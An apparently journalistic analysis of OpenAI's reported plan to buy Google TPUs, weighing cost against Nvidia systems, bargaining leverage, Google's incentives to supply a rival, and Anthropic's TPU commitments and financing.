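Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis made the most detailed independent comparison. In November 2025 they compared the total cost of ownership of Ironwood with that of the GB200 and GB300, two Nvidia systems of the time. This measure adds up the price of the hardware, electricity, building and upkeep over the hardware's working life. They estimated that Google's own cost per chip was about 44% below that of the GB200, mainly because Nvidia earns a much higher margin on its systems than Broadcom earns on TPUs.

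OpenAI would also have to pay Google's margin. Patel and colleagues estimate that, with this margin included, renting Ironwood costs an outside customer up to 30% less per hour than renting the GB200 and about 41% less than renting the GB300. They based the margin on what they believed Anthropic was paying.

A lower hourly price saves less if the chip also does less work per hour. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% below the GB200's, so with the full 30% discount, each unit of peak speed costs about 78% as much as on the GB200 (0.70 ÷ 0.90). The actual saving depends on how much of its peak speed each chip reaches in practice. The table assumes the GB200 reaches 30% of its peak, a rule of thumb for training, and varies the percentage OpenAI might reach on TPUs.

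| Share of peak speed achieved on the TPU | Cost of the same work, compared with a GB200 at 30% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% more |
| 23% | About the same |
| 30% | 22% less |
| 40% | 42% less |

The saving thus disappears if OpenAI's software uses the TPU only about three-quarters as well as the GPU. Patel and colleagues expect a skilled customer to use the TPU better than the GPU. They argue that Nvidia and AMD chips can't sustain their advertised speeds because the power supply can't support the necessary clock rate. Even in tests designed to get the most out of a chip, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, reached above 70% of its advertised speed, and AMD's MI300 series reached 50% to 70%. Google had less reason to overstate the TPU's speed when it was making the chips mainly for itself.

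These estimates suggest that OpenAI wants TPUs to save money, but they aren't conclusive. They cover renting, whereas OpenAI reportedly plans to buy, and they compare the previous generation of chips. For 2027, OpenAI would be choosing between Google's eighth-generation TPUs and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's margins are so high that it could cut its prices a lot and still make money, so OpenAI could use the threat of buying TPUs to seek a discount.

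### Does OpenAI want leverage over Nvidia?

Patel and colleagues claimed in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia hardware before deploying any TPUs. In their view, Nvidia feared losing the leading AI companies to Google but did not want to cut prices, which would have reduced its profit margins and alarmed investors. Instead, it gave its customers money by investing in them.

The 30% figure is roughly consistent with the letter of intent. An investment of $100 billion for 10 GW is $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's equipment costs at least $35 billion per gigawatt, so the investment would be at most 29% of the price.

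But OpenAI gives Nvidia shares in return for the money, so this was not an ordinary discount. If the shares are worth what Nvidia pays, OpenAI has raised capital and still pays full price for its chips. It saves only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares or accepts terms that other investors would refuse. The $100 billion was also only an intention. If Nvidia invests only $30 billion in total, the same calculation gives 6% to 9%.

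The timing is also weak evidence that the TPU rental sped up OpenAI's deal with Nvidia or improved its terms. The letter of intent came three months after the rental was reported, and Nvidia may well have been worried. But OpenAI also announced enormous deals with AMD, Broadcom and Amazon within six weeks of the letter, so it would probably have needed a large Nvidia deal even if it had never used a TPU. Nvidia was also becoming a major investor in general. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of its 2027 financial year, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year before.

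The Ohio agreement is better evidence of OpenAI's leverage. According to Nvidia's filing, it receives exclusivity "in exchange for the guarantees". Exclusivity is valuable to Nvidia only if OpenAI might otherwise have filled some of the site with other companies' chips. Nvidia accepted up to $105 billion of risk partly to prevent that, which suggests that credible alternatives get OpenAI better terms.

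OpenAI still has a reason to bargain with Nvidia, because it needs credit for the rest of the Ohio site and Nvidia alone decides whether to guarantee it. A plan to buy TPUs, made public two months after the first guarantee, might encourage Nvidia to agree, though nothing public shows that OpenAI intended this. The plan could also annoy Nvidia and make it less willing to help.

The size of the order would be the best clue to OpenAI's motive. If OpenAI only wants leverage over its current chip suppliers, it needs software that works on TPUs and perhaps a modest order to make the threat of switching believable. An order for hundreds of thousands would mean it wants to use them.

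### The case against buying

The main practical objection is that supporting TPUs would spread OpenAI's engineers too thinly. OpenAI already has to support chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, with Jalapeño still to come, so TPUs would be the sixth design. Each design needs its own kernels, which engineers have to rework whenever OpenAI changes the structure of its models. Few people can do this well, and working on TPUs would take them away from making the next model faster on hardware OpenAI already has.

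At a large enough scale, the savings from using TPUs outweigh the salaries of the engineers needed to program them. Suppose TPUs did the work of one gigawatt of Nvidia equipment for 10% less. Nvidia's lowest figure for that equipment is $35 billion, so OpenAI would save $3.5 billion, enough to pay 1,000 engineers $1 million a year for three and a half years. At a 20 MW site, the same 10% would save only $70 million, and the effort might not be worthwhile. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on TPUs and other hardware, which shows that a frontier lab can manage several kinds of chip, though it had help from its compiler experts from Google. Ho's team gives OpenAI experience with TPU hardware, but programming a chip takes different skills from designing one.

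If Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, is as efficient as the company says, OpenAI will have less need for Google's chips for inference. But Jalapeño is a first attempt with no record in large-scale use, and OpenAI has presented it only as an inference chip. Google's TPUs have trained every version of Gemini. Buying some would protect OpenAI if Jalapeño performed worse than expected, and would give it a second way to train models if Nvidia's systems were late.

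LeMagIT objects because it doubts that reselling the extra computing time will be profitable. The worry is reasonable for a company that plans to raise its revenue more than twentyfold in five years. Futurum calls Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio "demand insurance for a tenant whose obligations dwarf its income". If customers don't arrive as planned, a company that owns its machines is left with them and can't just let a rental contract run out.

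This objection is mostly about how much compute OpenAI is buying, and it applies equally to GPUs. TPUs would reduce the risk if they replaced more expensive Nvidia systems in OpenAI's existing plan, but increase it if OpenAI bought them in addition to what it already planned. Neither The Information nor Bloomberg reported which OpenAI intends.

TPUs carry an extra financial risk because they would be harder to pass on to another company. Nvidia argues that if OpenAI left the Ohio site, other companies could take over the GPUs there, because so many already write software for them. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that far fewer companies could take over a hall full of TPUs. OpenAI could reduce this risk by leasing the TPUs or by getting Google to agree in advance to take them back.

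## Why would Google supply a rival instead of keeping the chips?

Google has not explained why it would sell TPUs to OpenAI, though its executives have given general reasons for selling them to outsiders. The case for supplying OpenAI in particular depends mostly on whether Google would otherwise use the chips itself and how easily OpenAI could find computing power elsewhere.

### When a sale to a rival pays

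Google comes out ahead if

m > v + d × L

Here m is the profit on the sale, and v is the profit the same chips would have earned inside Google. If the sale doesn't reduce the chips available for Google's own use, v is zero. The share of the compute that OpenAI could not get elsewhere is d, and L is the profit Google would lose on Gemini if OpenAI gained all of the compute. The harm Google could prevent by refusing to sell is dL. If OpenAI could replace nine-tenths of the TPUs with other chips, refusing would prevent only a tenth of L.

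Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sale earns Google $10 billion, OpenAI could get 90% of the compute elsewhere if Google refused, and Gemini would lose $30 billion if OpenAI gained all of it. Refusing the sale would then prevent 10% of Gemini's loss, or $3 billion. If the chips are extra, so that v is zero, Google gives up $3 billion to earn $10 billion and should sell. If Google would have made $12 billion by using the chips itself, the sale costs it that $12 billion plus the $3 billion, which is more than it earns, so it should keep them.

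The table shows Google's gain or loss for other values of d and v, with the same invented figures for m and L.

| Share of the compute OpenAI could not replace (d) | All the chips are extra (v = 0) | Half are extra (v = $6 billion) | None are extra (v = $12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gains $7 billion | Gains $1 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| 0.3 | Gains $1 billion | Loses $5 billion | Loses $11 billion |
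| 0.5 | Loses $5 billion | Loses $11 billion | Loses $17 billion |

If none of the chips are extra, Google gives up $12 billion to earn $10 billion, so it loses money even if the buyer is a trading firm with no chatbot. The decision therefore depends first on whether the chips are extra, and only then on rivalry. Even when all of them are extra, the sale is not worthwhile for Google if OpenAI would have no replacement for more than a third of the compute.

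Analysts' estimates give a rough idea of how large m is in practice. In the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that Google's TPU systems bring in about $35 billion in revenue per gigawatt, with an operating margin in the low 30s per cent. A one-gigawatt order would then earn Google about $11 billion in operating profit.

L is much harder to estimate. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's own revenue at a rate of only $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. But Gemini also writes answers in Google Search, and Alphabet reported $60.4 billion of revenue from search and related advertising in the first quarter alone. $11 billion is about 0.9% of five years' revenue at that rate. So even if all the chips were extra, a one-gigawatt sale would roughly break even if it helped OpenAI take 1% of that revenue over five years.

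Google could also avoid the harm to Gemini by selling the same chips to someone else. Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian told investors in October that more than 100 significant customers already use TPUs and that demand is extraordinary, Haranas reported. If a bank would pay as much as OpenAI, Google should prefer the bank, though few banks need a gigawatt of chips. OpenAI is the better customer only if it pays more or orders chips that nobody else would take.

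### Would a refusal weaken OpenAI?

Input foreclosure means refusing to supply a rival with something it needs, or supplying it on worse terms, in order to weaken it. The idea draws on *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), in which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit by making its competitors' production more expensive, even if they stay in business. Competitors with higher costs have to charge more or produce less, so they lose some customers without the company having to start a price war, which would cost it money from the first day.

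Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop worked out when a refusal to supply has this effect in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990). In their model, two suppliers make the same input for two companies that compete to sell a finished product. The suppliers undercut each other until the price of the input falls to its cost. Then one supplier merges with one of the sellers and stops supplying the other. The second supplier no longer has a competitor for the unmerged seller's business, so it raises its price. That seller's costs go up, and the merged company gains customers.

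The strategy works because only one other supplier is left. Several suppliers would keep undercutting each other, so the refusal would achieve little. Even with one, the strategy can fail, because the seller facing higher input prices can merge with that supplier and get the input at cost. To prevent this, the merged company may have to keep offering the input at a price low enough to make a second merger unattractive.

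Like the merged company in the model, Google makes both the chips (TPUs) and a competing product (Gemini). But OpenAI already has several other suppliers, and it built its leading models without relying on TPUs. OpenAI has also begun to protect itself, as the model predicts. Its Jalapeño chip would give it its own supply, and Nvidia, its largest supplier, has invested in OpenAI and so has an interest in its success. If Google refused to sell, OpenAI would mostly go back to its other suppliers.

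If Google kept the chips, some of the extra business would go to Nvidia, which would be under less pressure to lower its prices. That would also hurt Google, which buys Nvidia's GPUs for its own cloud. On Alphabet's April call, Pichai described them as "a core part" of Google's range.

This argument is weaker if those suppliers don't have enough chips to sell in 2027, which may happen because they mostly depend on the same factories and memory makers as Google. In a severe shortage, d would be high because OpenAI could not easily replace the TPUs, and v would be high because Google would have more use for them itself. OpenAI would presumably offer a better price, which would raise m, but the price would have to be much better to make up for both. Selling to a rival is safer when chips are plentiful, but the rival then has less reason to pay a high price.

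### Samsung and Apple

Samsung faced a similar choice with Apple. It made the main processor for the first iPhone in 2007 and kept making Apple's processors even after Apple sued it in 2011 for allegedly copying the iPhone. Apple began moving this work to TSMC in 2014. In 2017, Apple adopted a new type of screen, called OLED, for the iPhone X. Samsung was the only company that could make enough of these screens, and it supplied them too.

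That October, the Wall Street Journal published estimates from the research firm Counterpoint that show why Samsung was willing to supply Apple. Counterpoint expected Samsung to take in about $110 from parts for each iPhone X and $202 from parts for each of its own Galaxy S8 phones. But it expected Apple to sell 130 million phones and Samsung only 50 million, so Samsung's parts business would take in about $14 billion from the iPhone X and $10 billion from the Galaxy S8. The iPhone X forecast was probably too high, since Apple dropped the phone after a year.

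Apple could not have bought enough of the screens elsewhere, so d was high. Samsung's sale still made sense because L was fairly small. Without OLED, Apple could have kept using the older screens from that year's iPhone 8, and most of its customers would probably have stayed. Samsung had also expanded its screen production to serve Apple, so it did not have to take screens from its own phones.

Google can't expand as freely, because it depends on TSMC and the memory makers. OpenAI could also use TPUs to train a better model, which could win customers from Gemini for years and help OpenAI's researchers build the model after that, whereas an OLED screen in one phone doesn't help a rival design the next. L is therefore likely to be larger for Google than it was for Samsung, and harder to predict. Apple's move to TSMC also suggests that a rival may be a temporary customer, especially one that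 is developing its own chips, as OpenAI is.

### Are the sold chips extra chips?

Google is short of compute. Pichai told investors on Alphabet's April call that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. On the same call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how Google thinks about pricing TPUs for sale when it earns such high returns from renting out computing power. Pichai said nothing specific about price, but replied that Google looks at the return on the capital it invests and is "opportunistic" about direct sales.

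Kurian's comments in September made Nowak's question harder to answer. *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026) quotes him as saying that Google's AI servers as a whole earn back their cost in less than two years, and that Google's own chips do so in half the time GPUs take. He also said that most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts is in five-year commitments.

In *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, Liu (2026) interprets the remark to mean that TPU servers pay for themselves in less than a year. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the words Haranas quotes, because the two-year average already includes TPUs. For example, if Google spent equally on both kinds of server, GPUs could take 32 months to pay for themselves and TPUs 16, for an average of 24.

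Even if a TPU system took 16 months to bring in as much revenue as it cost, renting it out would be much more profitable than selling it. Suppose the system costs Google $1. At that rate, it would bring in $3.75 over a five-year contract. Google also has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. At Google Cloud's overall operating margin of about 36% in the third quarter of 2026, the rental would earn a profit of about $1.35. If Google instead sold the system at a 32% margin, it would charge $1.47 and earn 47 cents.

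The calculation is rough because Google Cloud's margin covers many other products, and because a rental customer pays over five years, while a buyer pays much sooner and takes the risk that the chips become outdated. But renting comes out almost three times as profitable, so Google has good reason to sell only chips it could not soon use or rent out. It may have such chips because it lacks the buildings and power to run them, or because the customer's order leads to the production of chips that Google would not otherwise have bought.

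Pichai's comments in July suggest that buildings and power are part of the problem. In *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026), he said that Google was increasingly placing TPUs in other companies' data centres when customers wanted computing infrastructure. He called this a way to "balance" demand, so that Google could keep as much of its available compute as possible for developing frontier models and for its own products. His example was the joint venture with Blackstone, and Google gave a similar reason for its agreement with Oracle.

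Using other companies' sites can also save Google money. In the first quarter of 2026, about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. When a customer provides the building, Google avoids much of the cost of data centres and networking. But OpenAI is short of sites too, so its buildings help Google only if OpenAI or its partners have space that Google could not have leased or used itself.

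Another of Pichai's remarks suggests that Google could have used some of the sold chips itself. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that he tied the growth of sales to supply constraints and to what Google needs for its frontier models. If every sold chip were surplus, Google would not have to limit sales to meet Gemini's needs. Google gives its frontier models priority and still keeps most TPUs for itself or its rental customers, so it could sell a modest number without taking many from Gemini.

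How many chips Google gives up also depends on when OpenAI orders. If the order comes early enough, Google can reserve more memory and more capacity at TSMC, and most of OpenAI's chips may be additional to those Google had already planned. For delivery in early 2027, Google would probably have to supply OpenAI largely from production it had already arranged. Fast delivery would be the most valuable to OpenAI, which needs capacity quickly, but it could also leave Google with the fewest chips for other uses.

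Kan and colleagues argue that Google has already sold too much. They say Meta and SpaceX rent out spare computing capacity on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers, while Google has signed long contracts committing large amounts of capacity to Gemini's competitors that it cannot take back. This is a serious objection because v depends on what the chips would be worth to Google over several years. Google may badly need a chip a year after signing a contract for it, even if the chip seemed surplus at the time, and a sale is even harder to reverse than a rental.

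### What Google has said and what analysts infer

Google has publicly given some reasons for selling TPUs to outside customers. Analysts and journalists have inferred others, and some follow from how the chip business works.

| Reason | Basis | How it would help Google |
|---|---|---|
| Larger volumes | Stated by Google | Spreads fixed costs over more chips |
| A wider market | Stated by Google | Reaches customers who won't rent from Google's cloud |
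| Other companies' buildings and power | Stated by Google as a way to balance demand; the saving is an inference | Keeps more of Google's own capacity for Gemini |
| Better software through outside users | Inference | Makes TPUs easier to sell to the next customer |
| Taking revenue from Nvidia | Inference | Adds sales and may lower the price Google pays for GPUs |
| A hedge against Gemini falling behind | Inference | Provides income if OpenAI wins customers from Google |

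Replying to Nowak on Alphabet's call, Pichai said that selling TPUs brings economies of scale and helps Google invest in the next generation. A chip's design costs the same whether Google makes a thousand or a million, and Google has more designs to pay for than before. Vahdat counted four new TPU systems in 2026.

The saving on design is probably small compared with the profit on the sale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generation costs $2 billion to design and Google makes four million chips for its own use. If Google makes another million for OpenAI, the design cost per chip falls from $500 to $400, which saves Google $400 million on its own chips. That is 4% of the $10 billion profit in the earlier example. Larger orders might help Google more by getting it better treatment from TSMC and the memory makers, though suppliers that are already sold out have little reason to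 give discounts.

Pichai and Kurian have both said that direct sales widen Google's market. According to Haranas, Kurian told investors in October that putting TPU systems in other companies' data centres also widens it. This explains why Google would sell chips as well as rent them, but it is a weaker argument for selling to OpenAI, because more potential customers are useful only if Google has chips for them. Pichai said that in April Google could not fully serve the customers it already had.

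Kurian addressed the question of supplying rivals most directly when asked why Google sells computing power to Anthropic, which also competes with Gemini. He said this was a natural consequence of being a "platform company", according to Kan and colleagues. In December 2025, he had similarly told Fortune (2025) that "we're creating opportunity for everybody" as the market grows. Google's customers can use either Google's chips or Nvidia's, with AI models from Google or other companies.

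The platform argument is somewhat persuasive, because a business that builds its products on Google's chips has to trust that Google won't cut it off if the two become competitors. Supplying OpenAI would be convincing evidence that it won't. The growing market is less reassuring, because Google and OpenAI could both gain revenue while OpenAI took the more valuable customers. Google's loss would count in L even if Gemini kept growing.

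These sales could plausibly improve the software for TPUs, though Google hasn't mentioned this benefit in its public explanations. Outside customers find faults that Google's engineers miss, and programmers who learn to use TPUs at one company can take that skill to another. OpenAI could be especially helpful because it is a major user of PyTorch, which Google wants to run well on TPUs. It also created Triton, an open-source language for writing GPU kernels, and a version that worked well on TPUs would make it easier for others to switch. But OpenAI would have good reason to keep its best TPU code to itself, since Google could use that code for Gemini, so Google could count on bug reports but perhaps not much more.

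The idea that Google wants to take business from Nvidia comes mainly from outside the company. The Information called OpenAI's plan a boost for a rising competitor to Nvidia. When Kurian boasted about the size of Google's chip business in September, he compared it with the chip businesses of other large cloud companies. Google also has reasons to stay on good terms with Nvidia, since it rents out Nvidia's GPUs and expects to be among the first to offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

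Google would profit from selling TPUs to OpenAI even if Nvidia lost no sales. Nvidia's revenue might not fall if OpenAI bought TPUs in addition to all the GPUs it already plans to use. If stronger competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, Google would save money on GPUs, but it would gain little advantage over OpenAI because OpenAI and every other buyer would save too.

The last inferred reason is that chip sales protect Google in case Gemini loses to its competitors. Kan and colleagues made the most pessimistic version of this argument in August 2026, after a change of leadership at Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Gemini. They wrote that Gemini's chances of catching up with the best models had fallen to zero, and that Google Cloud would benefit because it would no longer have to compete with Gemini's developers for chips.

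*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was at the top of one AI index by late October. Customers' direct use of Google's models through its programming interface had also grown by 40% in three months. Google evidently has not given up on Gemini, but it could still want to sell chips as a hedge, since the lead changes often and nobody can be sure who will have the best model when OpenAI's TPUs arrive.

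A one-time sale is a poor hedge, however, because Google receives the same price whether OpenAI succeeds or fails. Google has better hedges in its Anthropic shares, which become more valuable if Claude wins customers from Gemini, and in the revenue it would presumably earn whenever its cloud customers used OpenAI's models. The chip sale would protect Google mainly by getting OpenAI's software to run on TPUs. If demand for Gemini then fell, Google would have spare chips and a large customer that could use them immediately.

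## How large is Google's chip business, and can it challenge Nvidia?

Google's chip sales are still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google sold about $1.2 billion of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, roughly what Nvidia now takes in every day. But Google has signed orders that could bring its yearly chip sales to about a quarter of Nvidia's current revenue by the end of 2027. Most of those orders come from Anthropic, and Google can fill them only if its suppliers deliver enough chips and memory.

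### Google's known customers

Kurian counted more than 100 TPU customers in October. According to Haranas, they start on Google's cloud, so most of them probably rent the chips. Kurian hopes they will later buy TPU systems too. The customer count is a poor guide to volume, since a bank testing a few hundred chips might be counted alongside Anthropic.

Few of the contracts have a known size.

| Customer | What it gets | Known size | Date |
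|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents TPUs from Google Cloud and leases TPU systems through Broadcom | Up to a million TPUs, then about 3.5 GW more from 2027 | October 2025 and April 2026 |
| Meta | Rents TPUs from Google Cloud | Part of "many hundreds of thousands" that Google will rent to Meta and Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Estimate from August 2026 |
| Crux AI, Google's joint venture with Blackstone | TPU systems for a new cloud service | A reported $16.8 billion; 500 MW planned for 2027 | 2026 |
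| Oracle | TPU systems for its own cloud | Not public | Announced October 2026 |
| Fluidstack, a specialist cloud company | Runs TPUs in its data centres | Not public | Before Oracle |

If the Crux AI contract covers the venture's first 500 MW, it is worth about $34 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the $35 billion that Kan and colleagues use for all TPU system sales, which somewhat supports their estimates.

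The customers in the table overlap. Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of data-centre development and operations, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (2026). Some of the TPUs in Fluidstack's buildings may therefore be the ones Anthropic leases.

Meta is the closest comparison to OpenAI, because it also builds its own AI models and competes with Google. Kan and colleagues describe Meta's deal as a rental and don't give a price. A renter can return to Nvidia when the contract ends, so Meta is taking a smaller risk on TPUs than a buyer would.

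### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer. In 2025 it ordered up to a million TPUs, or about one gigawatt of capacity, due in 2026. In April 2026, Broadcom disclosed that it would supply Anthropic with roughly 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it owed Google Cloud at least $114.5 billion. It raised that minimum to $121.3 billion in an amendment a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

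| Contract | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five years | Signed leases; Anthropic can pay part of the rent with notes instead of cash |
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| More TPU compute from Google and other providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | An estimate that depends on price, delivery and other conditions |

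*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives the lease total, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms of the Google Cloud contract. The cloud minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay Google the difference. Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

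The cloud contract covers more than TPUs. Google also rents out Nvidia's GPUs and sells storage and other services, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the $121.3 billion is for TPUs.

Parekh adds up the three commitments and concludes that about half of Anthropic's compute spending is tied to Google's chips, which is probably too high. His TPU figure includes the estimate for 2028 to 2031, but the total he compares it with apparently does not, because Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of commitments. With the amended figures, the two signed contracts come to $282.5 billion, or 32% of the total. Adding the estimate to both the TPU figure and the total raises the share to about 40%.

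Even at 32%, TPUs are ahead of Nvidia at Anthropic. Rijo calculates that at most about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals use Nvidia's GPUs. The largest of these is a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Zinner notes that either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice after an initial period ending in early 2027. Anthropic has therefore promised more money for Google's hardware and services than for Nvidia-based capacity, and on stricter terms.

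Google still depends on Anthropic being able to pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The near future is less worrying, since Sean reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and that Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. Revenue was also growing by 47% a quarter. The danger is a slowdown in two or three years, when many of the leases will have started and Anthropic can no longer reduce them.

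Reported figures for private contracts can be unreliable. An earlier news report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, but the prospectus shows a much lower minimum over a longer period. Zinner cautions that the two figures may describe different agreements. Any early figure for an OpenAI order could also be unreliable, especially if it combines a guaranteed minimum with an option to buy more.

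### How Google and Broadcom divide the money

When a customer rents TPUs from Google Cloud, Google receives all the rent. It has already paid Broadcom or MediaTek for their part in making the chips, so those companies earn the same whether or not the rental is profitable.

When Anthropic bought 400,000 TPUs in 2025, Broadcom received the estimated $10 billion purchase price, and Google presumably earned a fee for its design and software. Neither company has published the terms.

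In its newer direct sales, Google is the seller and receives the full $35 billion or so per gigawatt. Its profit is what remains after its costs, including whatever it pays Broadcom. The 2025 purchase allows a rough check on the profit that Kan and colleagues expect Google to make. It priced 400,000 TPUs at $10 billion, which is $25 billion per gigawatt at a million TPUs per gigawatt. Google now charges $10 billion more than that, and the difference is about equal to the expected profit, although the two prices are for different generations of chip.

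A company set up to lease TPUs to Anthropic borrowed $34.5 billion to buy the racks, according to Epoch AI. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the debt from the rent. Lenders would normally charge a young company like Anthropic a high rate, so Broadcom and Google have both made commitments that reduce the lenders' risk. Broadcom's guarantee is capped at $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

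Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic pay part of its rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

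Interest probably explains why there are two figures for the Broadcom leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the five-year lease payments at $125.2 billion without interest. Repaying that amount in equal quarterly instalments at 10% interest would cost about $161 billion, almost exactly the higher figure. The lower figure also fits the size of the order, since $125.2 billion would buy about 3.6 GW at Google's estimated price, and Broadcom announced 3.5 GW.

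If that reading is right, and Google sold all the systems at a 32% margin, then for every $100 of rent Anthropic pays:

- about $22 is interest for the lenders and Broadcom
- about $25 is operating profit for Google
- about $53 covers Google's costs, including the payments to Broadcom, which in turn has to pay its own suppliers.

The same TPU can therefore appear as a sale in Google's accounts, as chip revenue in Broadcom's and as rent in Anthropic's. The bank Mizuho estimates that Broadcom's revenue from Anthropic will be $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Adding those amounts to a forecast of Google's TPU sales could count much of the hardware twice.

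Broadcom depends far more on Anthropic than Google does. A year of Anthropic's commitments to Broadcom equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), while a year of its Google Cloud minimum equals about 4% of Alphabet's. Broadcom also carries more of the risk on the leases. Google gets paid when it delivers the systems and is then exposed only to whatever it has guaranteed, while Broadcom could lose money for years afterwards if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom therefore has a strong interest in an order from OpenAI, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic. It already works with OpenAI on Jalapeño.

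### How TPU sales compare with Nvidia's

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its data-centre business brought in about 93% of that revenue.

Kan and colleagues expect TPU system sales to reach an annual rate of $120 billion by the end of 2027. Parekh also shows a forecast of $138 billion for 2028, which he credits only to "one analyst", without giving a date or assumptions.

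| TPU system sales | Average per quarter | Share of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $1.2 billion | 1% |
| Rate at the end of 2027 (forecast) | $30 billion | 26% |
| 2028 (forecast by an unnamed analyst) | $34.5 billion | 30% |

These shares flatter Google because Nvidia is growing too. If Nvidia's revenue doubled again by the end of 2027, the 26% would become 13%.

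Quarterly sales must rise 25-fold in a year and a half to meet the forecast for 2027. The contracts Google has already signed make that more plausible. Kan and colleagues estimated in August that it had a backlog of more than $150 billion for TPU systems, meaning signed contracts not yet counted as revenue. At $35 billion per gigawatt, sales of $120 billion are equivalent to 3.4 GW a year, so the forecast assumes that Google delivers at that pace and that the data centres are ready on time.

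Anthropic's 3.5 GW would be worth about $122 billion at the same price. If Google sells all of it, Anthropic accounts for up to four-fifths of the estimated backlog. Kan and colleagues think AI labs will soon sign further contracts of several gigawatts, adding more than $250 billion to Google Cloud's orders. Without such contracts, Google would have little left to deliver after filling Anthropic's order, and sales could fall after 2027. The unnamed analyst's figure for 2028 probably depends on new customers, or on Anthropic's additional TPU compute arriving early in the 2028–2031 period.

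Sales understate the number of TPUs, since Google uses most of them itself or rents them out. Kan and colleagues estimate that Anthropic will buy more than 20% of all the TPUs shipped from July 2026 to December 2027. If Anthropic's whole 3.5 GW order arrived in that time, total shipments would be less than 17.5 GW. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for six quarters, it would correspond to 14 to 18 GW, at the $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's equipment in Ohio is expected to cost.

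That would mean TPUs use almost as much power as Nvidia's GPUs, but 17.5 GW is a ceiling and probably well above the true figure. The deliveries to Anthropic start in 2027 and may continue beyond that year. If only half arrived by December 2027, the ceiling would be less than 9 GW. Google would still be making about half as much AI hardware as Nvidia, which makes it a far more serious competitor than its sales suggest. Google also uses TPUs to train Gemini and answer searches, work for which it might otherwise have bought GPUs.

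Nvidia's lead is larger in profit. It earned $65.3 billion after tax in the latest quarter. If Google's quarterly chip sales reached $30 billion, it would earn about $10 billion from them before tax, at the margin Kan and colleagues expect. Google's partners take a share of the price, and customers have less reason to pay a high price for chips that still require extra software work.

### What an OpenAI order would add

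The size of the planned order is unknown, and published information doesn't narrow the range much. At Google's estimated price, an order of 100 MW would be worth $3.5 billion, about 2% of the August backlog. One gigawatt would be worth $35 billion, nearly a quarter of the backlog but equal to about four weeks of Nvidia's current revenue. An order of 3 GW would supply a large part of the capacity OpenAI needs to add by the end of 2027, and would be worth $105 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter.

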